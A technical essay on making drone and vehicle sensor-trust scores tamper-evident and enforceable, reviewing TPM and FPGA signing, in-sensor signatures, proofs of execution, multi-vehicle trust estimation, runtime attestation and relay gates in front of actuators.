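A TPM has its own protected counters and clock, and software can't read its private keys. The TPM 2.0 standard also lets a caller authenticate each command with a secret shared with the chip. The FPGA would hold this secret and attach a MAC to every request, with fresh nonces to prevent replays. Even if the messages travel through the host, malware there could then only delay or drop them.

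The designer has to protect the extend command in the same way. A TPM's start-up registers normally accept new values from any software, so malware could extend one with values that match no record. It couldn't erase the low scores, but the log would no longer match the register. A better place for the scores is in the TPM's protected memory slots, which can work like registers and require authentication.

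Even with a TPM, the FPGA needs a secret for its channel to the TPM. An attacker who learns that secret can get the TPM to sign anything they send. But the signing key stays in a chip designed to hold it, so the company can replace the channel secret without changing the drone's public identity.

Connecting a TPM only to the FPGA is simpler and gives the host no path to the TPM. If the host needs a TPM for its own start-up, the system needs a second chip. As Werling and colleagues note, a separate TPM communicates over an external bus, which a physical attacker could reach.

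SEALSQ's *The Post-Quantum Transition Has Started* (2026) announces a proof of concept that combines an FPGA with a TPM. This suggests commercial interest in combining the two, but a vendor's announcement is not evidence of how secure the channel between them is.

### Signing once a second

Signing is slow compared with hashing. Crosby and Wallach's server handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Each event took about 0.57 milliseconds with signing and 0.10 without, so signing took more than 80% of the time.

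A TPM is much slower than a server. If it took 200 milliseconds to sign a score and the circuit calculated 100 scores a second, 20 new scores would arrive during each signature, and the TPM would keep falling further behind.

The solution is to hash every record but sign only the latest hash, for example once a second. Each signature then covers the 100 new records and all earlier ones. The FPGA has to keep the latest hash in its own memory, because if the host kept it, malware could replace an unsigned batch and submit the replacement for signing.

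While the system keeps running, batching only delays detection. Malware can alter the host's copy of an unsigned record, but the next signature will expose the change. If the drone crashes or loses power, or malware blocks the TPM, that signature never arrives, and a one-second batch leaves up to 100 scores unprotected. Another 20 accumulate if the TPM takes 200 milliseconds to sign. At 20 metres per second, those 120 scores cover the last 24 metres of flight, which may be the part an investigator needs.

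Adding a MAC to each record would close most of this gap. A typical hashing circuit needs about 65 clock cycles for each 64-byte block, so at 100 MHz a MAC takes a few microseconds. But anyone who checks a MAC needs the secret key, and so could also forge one. This would satisfy the company, but it might not satisfy an insurer in a dispute. The FPGA could also request a signature as soon as the score falls sharply, without waiting for the end of the second.

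Some designs combine each batch of records in a hash tree. With 100 records in a batch, seven hashes, or 224 bytes, are enough to show that one record belongs to it, so the company needn't disclose the other 99. El Khatabi's format builds such a tree once a day and includes each day's result in the next day's record. At 100 scores a second, as many as 8.64 million scores would accumulate before the tree protected them. The format also sorts the hashes before combining them, so the order of the records can be recovered only from the counters inside them.

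El Khatabi concedes that a malicious gateway could drop records before it builds the tree. A drone's host could do the same if it assembled the batches, and the missing record could be the 0.46 score, which is another reason to do the batching in the FPGA. The format is still a proposal. *VTL* (2026), a later version, states that it is an independent submission without the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force.

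### SATA's window and its six barriers

*Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)*, which Oktenli released in March 2026, comes closest of the published designs to the whole scheme. It computes its trust score from a sliding window over the chain, so tampering with the chain can affect the score as well as the log. In a simple version with a window of 20 records, 17 passes and three failures give a score of 0.85. If malware could remove the three failures undetected, three older passes would replace them and the score would rise to 1.0. Numbering the records consecutively exposes the removal, because the numbers in the window would have gaps.

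A window also reacts slowly. If a camera module with a perfect record starts to fail every check, its score drops by only 0.05 each time and doesn't fall below the rover's downgrade threshold of 0.6 until the ninth failure. A design like this needs frequent checks or a rule that lets one serious failure override the average.

SATA has six barriers against replays. Barriers of these kinds normally work as follows:

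| Barrier | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Nonce | A report from before the verifier's latest request |
| Signature | A report that somebody invented or altered |
| TPM register values | A report from a device that started unapproved software |
| Sequence | Missing, repeated or reordered records |
| Counter | A return to an earlier state of the device |
| Freshness | A report that arrives too late |

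According to SATA's report, these barriers together keep the probability of a successful replay below $2^{-128}$, or about 3 in $10^{39}$. This assumes, as usual for SATA, that the TPM is intact and there is no physical attacker.

Numbers this small describe the chance of guessing or forging a cryptographic value. They leave out programming errors, leaked keys and faulty chips, which are far more likely. The overall risk has two parts:

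$$P(\text{replay})\le P(\text{replay}\mid\text{TPM intact})+P(\text{TPM not intact})$$

If one TPM in a million has a serious flaw, the second term is $10^{-6}$ and the first makes no practical difference. The barriers' strengths don't multiply either, because the signature, the register values and the counter all depend on the same TPM, and one flaw in the chip could defeat all three.

The bound also covers only replays, not new false scores that malware gets the TPM to sign. Such an attack can succeed even if every barrier works perfectly. The register values might not reveal the malware, because they may describe only the software that started. An intact TPM is therefore not enough to protect SATA against an attacker in the operating system. The design must also prevent the attacker from supplying the records that the TPM signs.

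Oktenli supports SATA with three kinds of testing. The first is a set of 45 automated tests, which check that the code gives the expected results at boundary values. They help catch mistakes but cover only the cases the author thought of.

The evaluation also includes 10,000 simulated runs with randomly generated conditions. Even if an attack had failed in every run, that would only show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so the bound of $2^{-128}$ has to come from cryptographic assumptions. The runs also reflect the author's models of how faults and attacks occur, and a real attacker may behave differently.

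Finally, Oktenli described the protocol in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program to explore all 18,892 states the model could reach. This is stronger evidence than random simulation because it covers every order of events within the model's limits. But the model must be small, since even a single 16-bit counter has 65,536 possible values, more than three times the model's total number of states. The check can reveal errors in the protocol's logic, but it doesn't test a real TPM or the software that implements the protocol.

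SATA is a self-published simulation study hosted on Zenodo, which does not peer-review its contents. Oktenli also lists modelling hardware dependencies as an open gap. The simulation, tests and TLA+ model are public, so other researchers can at least rerun them.

### BLADE-AGENT-HSM's narrow interface

*BLADE-AGENT-HSM*, the related design for AI agents, gives the host only five commands. Such a narrow interface could prevent the signing-on-request problem. For example, the host might be able to request the current authority level but not set it. However, an attacker could defeat this protection if even one command signed arbitrary data.

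The design's TPM registers cover the agent's rules for using tools and the approvals required before it can start other agents, in addition to the authority level, audit log and tamper state. A verifier could therefore detect changes to the rules as well as to the log.

No device has been tested, so the evidence for the design comes from an emulator that runs in a web browser. Oktenli supplies tests and reference results for the emulator, and compares a software-only version with one backed by the security module. The emulator can be used to check whether the five commands follow the specification, but not whether the key is safe from the host, because the emulated security module is itself a program on an ordinary computer. Oktenli claims no measurements of side channels (such as leaks through power use or timing) and no certification.

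## Whether the sensor readings can be trusted

The fourth premise is that the readings in the calculation are the ones the sensors produced. If it fails, the FPGA runs the approved circuit on false data, signs the result with the right key and adds it to the chain. On the delivery drone, this could happen in three ways:

1. The host alters the camera frames. The camera plugs into the companion computer, and a Linux driver copies each frame into memory that the FPGA reads. Malware can substitute frames that leave out a tree ahead.
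2. Malware gets into a sensor's own firmware. A lidar contains a small computer that turns laser echoes into distances, and malware there can delete the tree before the data leaves the sensor.
3. A false signal deceives an intact sensor. The satellite receiver works properly but picks up a counterfeit signal, and reports a position 200 metres from the true one.

The input digest in each record doesn't reveal false sensor readings. An investigator who recomputes the score from the stored readings gets an exact match, because the FPGA used the same false readings.

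The main defences cover different cases:

| Defence | Host alters frames | Compromised sensor firmware | False outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring the sensor to the FPGA | Yes | No | No |
| Authenticated link | Yes | No | No |
| Signing inside the sensor | Yes | Only if the chip signs before firmware handles the data | No |
| Attesting the sensor's firmware | No | Partly | No |
| Proof of execution | Yes | Yes, unless the approved program has an exploitable bug | No |
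| Comparing different sensors | If the host can't alter them all | If the other sensors are sound | If it doesn't deceive the other sensors too |
| Comparing several vehicles | If enough of the others are sound | If enough of the others are sound | If it doesn't deceive most of them |

### Keeping the host away from the data

The simplest remedy for altered frames is to wire the sensors to the FPGA, which then sends the host a copy. In the S3A experiment, the pendulum's sensor readings reached the FPGA without passing through the PC.

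A camera usually has a control connection separate from its data lines. This connection sets the exposure and frame rate, and can often turn on a test mode that outputs a fixed pattern. If the host controls this connection directly, malware on the host can darken the picture without altering the data the camera sends. The host's requests should therefore go through the FPGA, which can refuse settings outside an approved range.

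The FPGA also has to process the raw frames itself. If a neural network on the host finds the obstacles and the FPGA only scores the resulting list, malware on the host can alter the list. To prevent this, the FPGA needs either its own obstacle detection, which takes a lot of logic, or simpler checks that it can run on the raw data.

*Toward Sensor Measurement Reliability in Blockchains*, by Dominic Pirker and colleagues, describes a design in which a security module, instead of an FPGA, collects and signs the readings. The main controller has no direct connection to the sensor and can use only the module's limited set of commands.

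Some trusted execution environments achieve much the same on the host's own processor by giving protected software direct control of a sensor. Pennekamp, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Sensing in Supply Chains*, call this a trusted sensor and recommend it for monitoring goods in transit. They worry about companies that cover up incidents, such as a break in refrigeration. A delivery company might likewise want to falsify its own drone's record after a crash, so the drone's owner could be the attacker.

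### Authenticated links

Sometimes the sensor is too far from the FPGA for a direct wire, or its data has to pass through the host. The two ends can then share a secret key $k$, and the sensor attaches a tag to each frame $x_i$:

$$T_i=\mathrm{MAC}_k(i\,\|\,x_i)$$

The FPGA recalculates the tag and rejects the frame if the tags don't match. The counter $i$ exposes repeated and missing frames. Malware can still withhold frames, so the circuit must lower the score when one is missing. The faulty version 3 of the drone's circuit failed to do this.

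The tag covers exact bytes, so the FPGA needs the original frame to check it. Even legitimate cropping or compression by the host invalidates the tag. The keys also add some maintenance, because a mechanic who replaces a camera has to pair the new one with the FPGA. An attacker who can start the pairing procedure could enrol a fake camera.

A physical unclonable function lets the sensor avoid storing the key. In *VLSI Design of Trusted Virtual Sensors*, a chip regenerates its key from the start-up values of its memory cells and uses it to encrypt and authenticate its output. A virtual sensor estimates a quantity from a mathematical model instead of measuring it directly, so a poor model would produce poor estimates that still pass authentication.

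### A chip that signs its own recordings

A shared key can't convince outsiders such as an insurer, so some sensors sign with a private key instead. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation to link a physical process* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that measures, hashes and signs on one piece of silicon, about 3 by 3.8 millimetres.

The chip measures small voltages, and the researchers tested it on heart muscle cells in a dish. It signs the digitised signal, a stream of one million bits a second, in blocks of 10.24 seconds. For block $n$, with data $x_n$ and a flag $f_n$ that marks the first block after a reset, it calculates:

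$$h_n=H(x_n\,\|\,h_{n-1}\,\|\,f_n),\qquad \sigma_n=h_n^{\,d}\bmod N$$

The second formula is an RSA signature with a private exponent $d$ and a public modulus $N$. The chip signs each hash twice, once with a user-supplied key and once with a key built into the circuit. The first block uses a recent value from a public blockchain as $h_0$, and software later uploads each signature to the same blockchain. Cardes and colleagues used the times of these entries to show that the test recording took place between 14:34 and 14:40 on 6 August 2021.

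The signing circuit receives the signal straight from the sensing circuit, with no host software or sensor firmware in between. This is an advantage over a separate security chip, where someone could substitute data on the connection. But it means the signature covers raw data. Even for this simple voltage sensor, other software has to filter the bits to recover the voltage. If a lidar signed its raw echoes, the FPGA would have to turn them into distances. If the lidar's firmware calculated the distances before the chip signed them, compromised firmware could get a signature on anything, which is the signing-on-request problem again, inside the sensor.

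The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in the prototype. The chip doesn't generate its own keys, so its designers know the private keys and could sign manipulated data. It has no protection against reverse engineering and no counter that survives a loss of power, and nothing ties the published public key to a particular chip. It also pads the hashes with zeros before signing, which the paper describes as unsuitable for secure use. All of these seem fixable in a commercial product.

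Signing speed would matter more on a drone. Each RSA signature takes up to half a second and comes only at the end of a block, by which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second has covered more than 200 metres. The chip can output the data immediately, so the FPGA could act on it provisionally and drop the score if the signature proved invalid. Cardes and colleagues calculate that signing 60 blocks a second for live video looks feasible with modern chip technology, but they haven't built such a sensor.

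Cardes and colleagues acknowledge that a signing camera pointed at a screen would sign the picture on the screen. They expect a modern sensor's high resolution to reveal signs of the trick, but they report no test of this. IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), an announcement from one of the institutes involved, claims that there is "no opportunity to tamper with the data before it is secured", which is true of the digital data but not of what the sensor measures.

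### Proofs of execution on small devices

Most sensors with firmware don't sign raw data, so a verifier needs some other evidence about the firmware. A sensor could attest its firmware, as the FPGA attests its bitstream. *Secure Embedded Sensor Systems with Remote Attestation* (2025), a master's thesis, does this for biometric sensors on ordinary hardware such as a Raspberry Pi, and discusses that hardware's limits. A matching hash shows only that the approved program was in memory, not that it ran or produced a particular reading.

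A proof of execution fills this gap. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed one for very small microcontrollers. They called it VAPE in that paper, but later work, including *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024), calls it APEX. It adds a circuit that watches the processor and controls a one-bit flag, EXEC, which no software can write. If the drone's FPGA were the verifier, a reading would go as follows:

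1. The FPGA sends a random challenge and specifies where in memory the sensor program and its output belong.
2. When the processor reaches the program's first instruction, the circuit sets EXEC to 1.
3. The program reads the sensor and stores the result. The circuit resets EXEC to 0 if anything interrupts the program, if the processor leaves it early, or if another component accesses memory directly in the meantime.
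4. Afterwards, any change to the program, the output or the challenge also resets EXEC.
5. Code in read-only memory calculates a tag over the program $P$, the output $y$ and the settings $M$, which include the challenge and EXEC:

$$T=\mathrm{MAC}_{k_c}(P\,\|\,y\,\|\,M)$$

The key $k_c$ comes from the device's secret and the challenge. The FPGA calculates the tag for the approved program with EXEC at 1, and accepts the output only if the tag it received matches.

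Without the rules in steps 3 and 4, malware could run its own program, overwrite it with the approved one and then request the tag. It could also run the approved program in advance and save the harmless reading for the next challenge.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built the design on an FPGA version of the MSP430, a cheap microcontroller. The design and the attestation hardware it needs added 302 lookup tables to the processor's 1,904. A desktop computer took about three minutes to prove that the circuits follow their rules. As a demonstration, they converted a fire sensor's software by adding about 30 lines of code. The program contains the address of the port it reads, so a valid tag also shows that the temperature came from the right port.

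A faster sensor would be harder to convert. Measuring 8 kilobytes of program and output took about 900 milliseconds at 8 MHz. If the score needs a reading every 100 milliseconds, only about 900 bytes could be measured in that time, and the program's own running time would reduce that further. The standard version also forbids interrupts while the program runs, which may not work for a busy sensor, although the paper discusses a way to relax this rule.

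The proof doesn't cover bugs in the approved program. An attacker may be able to send input that makes a faulty program run its own instructions in the wrong order, and *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that APEX doesn't protect against such attacks by default. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave it to the verifier to test the program beforehand.

They describe the result as sensors that "cannot lie", which is too strong. If someone holds a lighter under the fire sensor, the approved program reads the right port and returns a high temperature with a valid proof, even though the building is not on fire.

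### Comparing sensors that work differently

A key inside the drone can't be used to detect a false signal from outside, because the sensor processes that signal as it would a genuine one. Authentication can help only if the sender of the genuine signal provides it. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, now authenticates some of its civilian navigation data, so a suitable receiver can reject invented data, but this doesn't stop every kind of false signal. Lidar has no such sender, because it detects its own light reflected from ordinary objects. False returns can make an obstacle appear where there is none or hide a real one. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion in Autonomy*, a dissertation that tested current perception algorithms in simulators, counts lidar as a critical part of the trusted computing base for this reason.

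The best available check is to compare sensors that rely on different physical principles. A false satellite signal can change a drone's reported position, but it can't directly affect the accelerometers. If the reported position jumps 200 metres in a second while the accelerometers indicate steady flight at 20 metres per second, one of the two must be wrong.

A gradual error is harder to detect because the accelerometers have errors of their own. If one of them reads too high by a constant $b$, the position calculated from it is off after $t$ seconds by:

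$$e=\tfrac{1}{2}bt^2$$

A constant accelerometer error of 0.02 metres per second squared produces a position error of 1 metre after 10 seconds and 36 metres after a minute. The safety layer has to tolerate a disagreement this large between its position sources to avoid constant false alarms, so it can miss a false position that stays within the tolerance. A camera that recognises landmarks is a useful third source because its error doesn't grow in the same way.

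These comparisons can also catch altered frames and compromised firmware, unless the attacker controls every input. Malware on the host can make the camera, lidar and satellite data agree if all three pass through Linux. Cardes and colleagues therefore suggest combining signed data from several types of sensor, which would force an attacker to deceive each one physically and consistently.

### MATE and comparisons between vehicles

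Other vehicles offer a further check because they see the same scene from different places, but a vehicle with valid keys can still send false data. *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to rate how far one machine should trust another. *Do You Trust Me?*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the survey, explains that controlling who can join a network is not enough when its members must coordinate in real time.

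Signing frames inside the camera doesn't solve this either. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that sharing raw sensor data takes a lot of bandwidth and is hard to secure, while sharing detected objects or their tracks takes less. The sending vehicle's software produces both, so a signature on the original frames doesn't cover them.

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) addresses such insiders with the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator (MATE), which compares what each vehicle reports with what it should have been able to see. MATE first uses lidar data to work out which areas were visible to each vehicle, since a drone behind a building shouldn't lose trust for failing to report a van on the other side. It then treats each match or mismatch as evidence and updates its estimate of trust with Bayes' rule. The estimate is a probability distribution, so it includes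 the uncertainty. MATE models trust as a hidden state that can change over time, because a vehicle that was sound a minute ago may since have been compromised. When it combines the vehicles' reports, it gives more weight to those from trusted vehicles.

The projected probability from subjective logic can serve as a simplified version of the update. With $r$ confirmations, $s$ contradictions and a base rate of 0.5, it is:

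$$t=\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

A drone with eight confirmations and two contradictions gets 0.75.

Hallyburton and Pajic found that MATE significantly reduced the error in the combined picture and accurately identified compromised vehicles in simulated attacks. Their related system for drones, described in *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (2025), lets each aircraft estimate trust without a central server. It also detected malicious participants in simulation. None of these results come from real vehicles, where calibration errors and delayed messages would also cause mismatches.

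MATE needs enough reliable vehicles to compare. If only two drones can see a street and they disagree ten times, the simplified formula gives both a trust score of 0.08, and the comparison can't show which one is wrong.

Scoring each drone's trust by whether other drones confirm its reports can fail badly when several sensors are deceived in the same way. Suppose a false signal hides a crane from two drones, but a third drone sees it. Over ten rounds, each deceived drone collects ten confirmations from the other and ten contradictions from the third, so its trust is 0.50. The third drone collects 20 contradictions, and its trust drops to 0.05. The combined picture then leaves out the crane, and the third drone looks compromised even though it was right. Attackers who coordinate their false reports could produce the same result.

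One false satellite signal could shift the reported positions of every drone in the area by the same amount, even if none of the drones had been hacked or were in contact with each other. The distances between them would still look right, so comparing those distances wouldn't reveal the shift. Detecting it would take something the signal doesn't affect, such as a roadside sensor at a surveyed position.

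### An untampered score and a correct score

Let $r$ be the readings that the sensors produced and $f$ the approved calculation. A score $s$ is untampered if:

$$s=f(r)$$

The fact that a score is untampered does not show that $r$ matches the world. Whether a score counts as untampered also depends on where the sensor ends. If compromised lidar firmware reports false distances, a score based on them is untampered if the firmware counts as part of the lidar, but tampered with if the lidar ends where the chip first digitises the echoes. A designer who claims that scores are untampered should therefore say where the sensor ends.

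A correct score reflects how reliable the sensors actually are. For a score that designers read as a probability, this means that among all the moments when the drone reports a score of $s$, the sensors are sound in that proportion:

$$P(\text{sensors sound}\mid s)=s$$

The sensors should be sound in about 850 of every 1,000 moments with a score of 0.85. Engineers can check this only by comparing the scores with independent measurements of what was there, for example on a test range.

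A score can be accurate or untampered without being both. If a false satellite signal gradually misleads the drone, its score of 0.85 is untampered but wrong. If a badly set threshold gives working sensors a score of 0.46, malware that raises it to 0.85 may make the score more accurate, even though the change invalidates its signature.

A score that passed every comparison on the test range may still be wrong under attack. The 850 out of 1,000 holds for the mix of fog, glare and faults that the engineers tested, but an attacker can choose situations in which the sensors agree on a wrong reading.

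## Checking the evidence in time and acting on it

A correct, signed score of 0.30 slows the drone only if something reads it and restricts the motors. The fifth premise is that this happens outside the compromised software and soon enough to help. If the FPGA sends its score only to the route planner on the companion computer, malware there can ignore the score and keep the drone flying past the point where the log will later show it should have landed.

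The device can check itself, or the check can come from another computer on the same vehicle, a remote server or the gate in front of the actuators:

| Checker | How malware on the host can interfere | Usual delay | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device's own security hardware | Block its alarms | Milliseconds | Refuse to start, restore old firmware |
| A peer on the same vehicle | Withhold replies, which counts as a failure | Seconds | Distrust the device, have it restarted |
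| A remote server | Cut the radio link | Seconds, or until after the flight | Refuse clearance, ground the fleet |
| The gate | Not at all, if the scoring hardware controls it directly | Milliseconds | Limit or block commands |

### The device itself

*Automotive Software Attestation* (Kaster, 2024) develops methods for self, peer and remote checks in cars. A car contains many electronic control units, small computers that each handle a function such as braking or steering. Many have a built-in security module, a separate processor core that can read the main core's program but keeps its own memory private.

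According to Kaster, the only time it is sure to be safe for the module to take control is before the main core starts, when the module can hold that core in reset. Once the car is moving, a fault in the module could shut down the brake controller just as malware could. If the module first detects a problem then, its only safe response may be to withhold the keys that the unit needs to authenticate its messages. A full shutdown may have to wait until the car next starts.

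A control unit also has to start so quickly that the module often can't check all of its memory first. Kaster's solution, sliced secure boot, treats the memory as a grid and checks one randomly chosen column at each start. With 64 columns, this made the check 9 times faster on one maker's chips and 23 times faster on another's. In the basic version, a change to 64 or more consecutive cells touches every column, so the check at the next start detects it. A change to a single cell has a 1 in 64 chance of detection at each start, and an even chance of going undetected for 44 starts. An altered trust threshold could be that small, so the module should check such settings in full at every start.

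Monitoring a moving car produces false alarms. Kaster cites a neural network that looked for intrusions in a car's internal messages and had a false-positive rate of 0.08%. A car can send more than a million of these messages an hour, so that rate would produce over 800 false alarms an hour, too many for the car to stop for each one.

### Other computers on the same vehicle

*A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (Dafoe, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes DACER, a system that repairs a control unit in two stages after it fails its check. The unit can restore the last good firmware in storage at once, because this doesn't disturb the running program. Clearing the malware from working memory requires a restart, and restarting a brake controller at the wrong moment could cause a collision. The unit doesn't have enough information about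 the traffic to determine when a restart is safe.

DACER therefore works as follows:

1. Each unit's TrustZone secure world spot-checks the unit's firmware. If a check fails, the storage controller restores the previous version.
2. At regular intervals, all the secure worlds calculate the same three things from a shared key and counter: which unit must answer a challenge, which units will verify the answer, and what the secret answer is.
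3. The challenged unit's secure world releases the answer only if the unit has passed every check since its last restart.
4. If the answer is wrong or missing, a verifier that has passed its own checks sends an authenticated alarm to the car's main controller.
5. The main controller picks a safe time and triggers a restart through a line that malware can't control.

Malware on the challenged unit can't avoid detection by not responding, provided that at least one verifier is uncompromised. But malware on a verifier can cause it to falsely report a healthy unit as compromised until the verifier's own checks detect the malware. If two verifiers are compromised and each has a 90% chance of having been caught, the chance of a false report is at most $1-0.9^2=0.19$. Dafoe and colleagues consider this tolerable because a false report only causes an unnecessary restart at a safe time.

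On a test network of six Raspberry Pis, each step of the peer check took less than 15 milliseconds, but waiting for a challenge takes much longer. If DACER challenged one of six units every second, a unit that had failed its own check would wait 5.5 seconds on average before its peers detected the failure. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 168 metres in that time. The malware then keeps running until the unit restarts, which for a brake controller may not happen until the end of the journey. Dafoe and colleagues leave the rule for when to restart to manufacturers, and suggest that a self-driving car might first drive itself to a safe place.

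Kaster's peer method is less drastic: a unit weighs how much it trusts a message against the harm that acting on it could do. In one example with two sensors, an intrusion detector can make the car rely less on one without switching it off, so a false alarm reduces accuracy somewhat but the car keeps working.

On the delivery drone, the autopilot board is the only obvious peer for the companion computer. The autopilot could require regular proof that the companion computer is sound and, if that proof fails, restart the computer while the drone hovers. Nothing could safely restart the autopilot before landing.

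### A server on the ground

A remote server is out of reach of malware on the drone and has the computing power for much more thorough checks. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea of an aircraft's flight recorder to software. A hash of the program can't show whether an attacker has made the approved program run its instructions in the wrong order. ARI therefore records which path the program took and when, so that a verifier can check the whole mission.

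Recording every jump a program makes is impractical. ArduCopter, a widely used drone autopilot, makes about 3.1 million recordable jumps a second, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a straightforward adaptation of earlier methods would slow it by 522%, enough to stop the drone from flying. ARI divides the program into isolated compartments and records the jumps inside the critical ones, but only entries and exits for the rest. When the code that keeps the drone level was marked as critical, ARI slowed ArduCopter by 10.7% or 17.2%, depending on how the program was divided. The average running times of 22 tasks all stayed within their limits, but occasional overruns remain possible.

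Timing matters because an attacker can destabilise a drone without changing its code. In one test, Wang and colleagues simulated jamming three out of every four satellite messages. A minor task then usually finished early, which made the task that sends navigation commands start at irregular times. ARI's timestamps showed the irregularity.

The verifier usually receives ARI's log after the mission. A workstation needed up to 10.4 minutes to check an hour of flight, so it could in principle keep up with a live drone. The drone would have to send about 1.4 megabits a second, since the log for that hour was 0.65 gigabytes, and malware that controlled the radio could block the transmission.

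Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ARTO*, argue that this kind of attestation detects attacks too late for real-time systems. In their design, the device checks short stretches of the program's path as it runs and reuses earlier results to save time, while a remote verifier checks the complete path. They report that the slowdown on drone and rover autopilots stayed within real-time limits.

The server is most useful before take-off, when a delay does little harm. The gate could keep the motors off until it receives a signed clearance containing a fresh nonce, and the server would issue the clearance only after checking the bitstream's hash. In flight, the drone needs a checker that doesn't depend on the radio.

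### Evidence with a deadline

Some decisions depend on a remote party even while the vehicle is moving. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer for a green light. The vehicle existed only in a driving simulator, which supplied its speed and distance. The other hardware was real: the on-board unit was a microcontroller, and the roadside computer was a Linux machine with a TPM.

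The TPM evidence covers the roadside computer, because a compromised one could give anyone a green light. The roadside computer checks the vehicle only by comparing its hardware address and firmware hash with a list. Both are easy to fake, and the study's threat model excludes such fakes.

A request arrives at time $t_r$, the decision comes at $t_d$, and the evidence behind it dates from $t_a$. The roadside computer may grant the request only if three conditions hold. The evidence must be valid, which means that the measurements match the approved values. It must also be fresh, and the decision must be timely:

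$$t_d-t_a\le F_{\max},\qquad t_d-t_r\le D=\frac{d}{v}$$

$F_{\max}$ is the maximum age the policy allows for evidence, and $D$ is the time a vehicle at distance $d$ and speed $v$ needs to reach the junction. A request has four possible outcomes: it succeeds, or it fails because the evidence is invalid, the evidence is stale or the decision is late. A yes-or-no gate would accept old evidence if it was valid, and would refuse tampered and unregistered devices without recording why.

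On the hardware, Nikou and colleagues produced one approval and two refusals for invalid evidence, one after they used an unregistered on-board unit and one after they altered a protected file on the roadside computer. They derived the stale refusals by calculation. No request could be refused for lateness because they had set the maximum evidence age, $F_{\max}$, equal to the decision deadline, $D$. Evidence collected before a request is at least as old as the time taken to decide on it, so every late decision also counted as stale.

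In 50 trials, the median time from request to decision was 420 milliseconds, and the 95th percentile was 559 milliseconds. Querying the verifier for its latest verdict took a median of 20 milliseconds because the query doesn't wait for a new TPM report. The verifier checks the machine every two seconds, so its verdict may be up to two seconds old when a request arrives.

With $F_{\max}=D$, the decision time $L$ and the age of the evidence at the request, $a$, must together fit into $d/v$. Using the 95th percentile for $L$ gives the minimum distance at which the vehicle has to ask:

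$$d_{\min}=v\,(L_{95}+a)$$

| Age of evidence at the request | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 8 m | 12 m | 17 m |
| 2 seconds | 36 m | 57 m | 78 m |
| 10 seconds | 147 m | 235 m | 323 m |

The verifier's settings allow at most ten seconds between checks. Nikou and colleagues tested 60 combinations of speed, distance and evidence age. With a check every two seconds, 46 combinations met all the conditions, compared with 24 with a check every ten seconds. When the checks stayed two seconds apart but every decision took five times as long, 27 combinations met them. More frequent checks are probably the easiest improvement because they require only a new setting.

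However, the larger distances depend on a choice of policy. Under the rule $F_{\max}=D$, a vehicle further away may rely on older evidence. Nikou and colleagues accept that a fixed age limit would be equally valid. With a 15-second limit, evidence that is ten seconds old would pass, and 17 metres would be enough at 110 km/h. A fixed limit also seems easier to justify, because the time malware has had to take over since the last check doesn't depend on where the vehicle is.

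Even the 17-metre figure is optimistic, because the traffic lights need time to change after the decision. The 95th percentile is based on only a few slow trials. The ages come from the verifier's settings because its timestamps were too coarse to measure them.

The study's most serious limitation is that the verifier, the software under examination and the program that made the decision all ran on the same machine. Malware that took over this machine could have suppressed or ignored a bad verdict, just as it could on the drone. Nikou and colleagues claim only that the system detects altered files when the decision-making program has not been compromised. For stronger protection, they suggest moving the verifier to another computer, or making the traffic-light controller a gate that obtains the verdict itself and refuses the request if none arrives.

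### A relay in front of the actuators

The *BLADE-AV Governance Node* report describes a design for cars in which an FPGA sets how much control the autonomy software may have, and a normally open relay enforces that limit. The relay conducts only while it has power, so if the FPGA withdraws permission or fails completely, the relay opens and commands no longer reach the electronic steering, brakes and throttle.

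When a wire connects the scoring circuit directly to the relay, the stop signal needs no signature because the host cannot change it on the way. The server and later investigators still need signatures. However, the relay cannot verify the circuit that controls it, so a bitstream altered to keep the relay closed would work unless the server's check before departure detected it.

BLADE-AV produced no unsafe actions in 1,200 simulated runs, 100 for each of 12 kinds of attack or fault. They included false sensor data, faults on the internal data bus and components that give contradictory information. If the runs are independent and the true rate of unsafe actions is $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{1200}$. This falls to 5% when:

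$$p=1-0.05^{1/1200}\approx 0.0025$$

So, at 95% confidence, unsafe actions could still occur in up to one run in 400. For a single kind of attack, tested in only 100 runs, the limit is about 3%.

As with SATA's simulated runs, those limits apply only to the kinds of attack Oktenli modelled. The simulation also can't reveal whether a real relay's contacts have welded shut, and hardware validation is still to come. The design aims for ASIL D, the strictest level of the car industry's functional safety standard, which sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. The 1,200 runs would be far too few to test that, even if each had lasted an hour.

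Engineers judging a gate also need to know how often it blocks safe commands, because a relay that never closed would have produced no unsafe actions either.

### Fixed limits without attestation

*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes Guarded Swarms, an architecture for groups of drones and ground vehicles in which an analogue circuit board sits between each vehicle's controller and its motors. Simple circuits on the board cap the thrust and how fast it can change, restrict it near obstacles, react if the vehicle tilts too far, and shut the motors down if they overheat. This gate uses no evidence about the software, and the paper explicitly leaves attestation, TPMs and secure boot out of scope.

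This avoids several of the earlier problems. The board has no bitstream to replace and no signing key to steal. It also doesn't have to detect a compromise first, because it works the same way whether a bad command comes from malware or a mistake.

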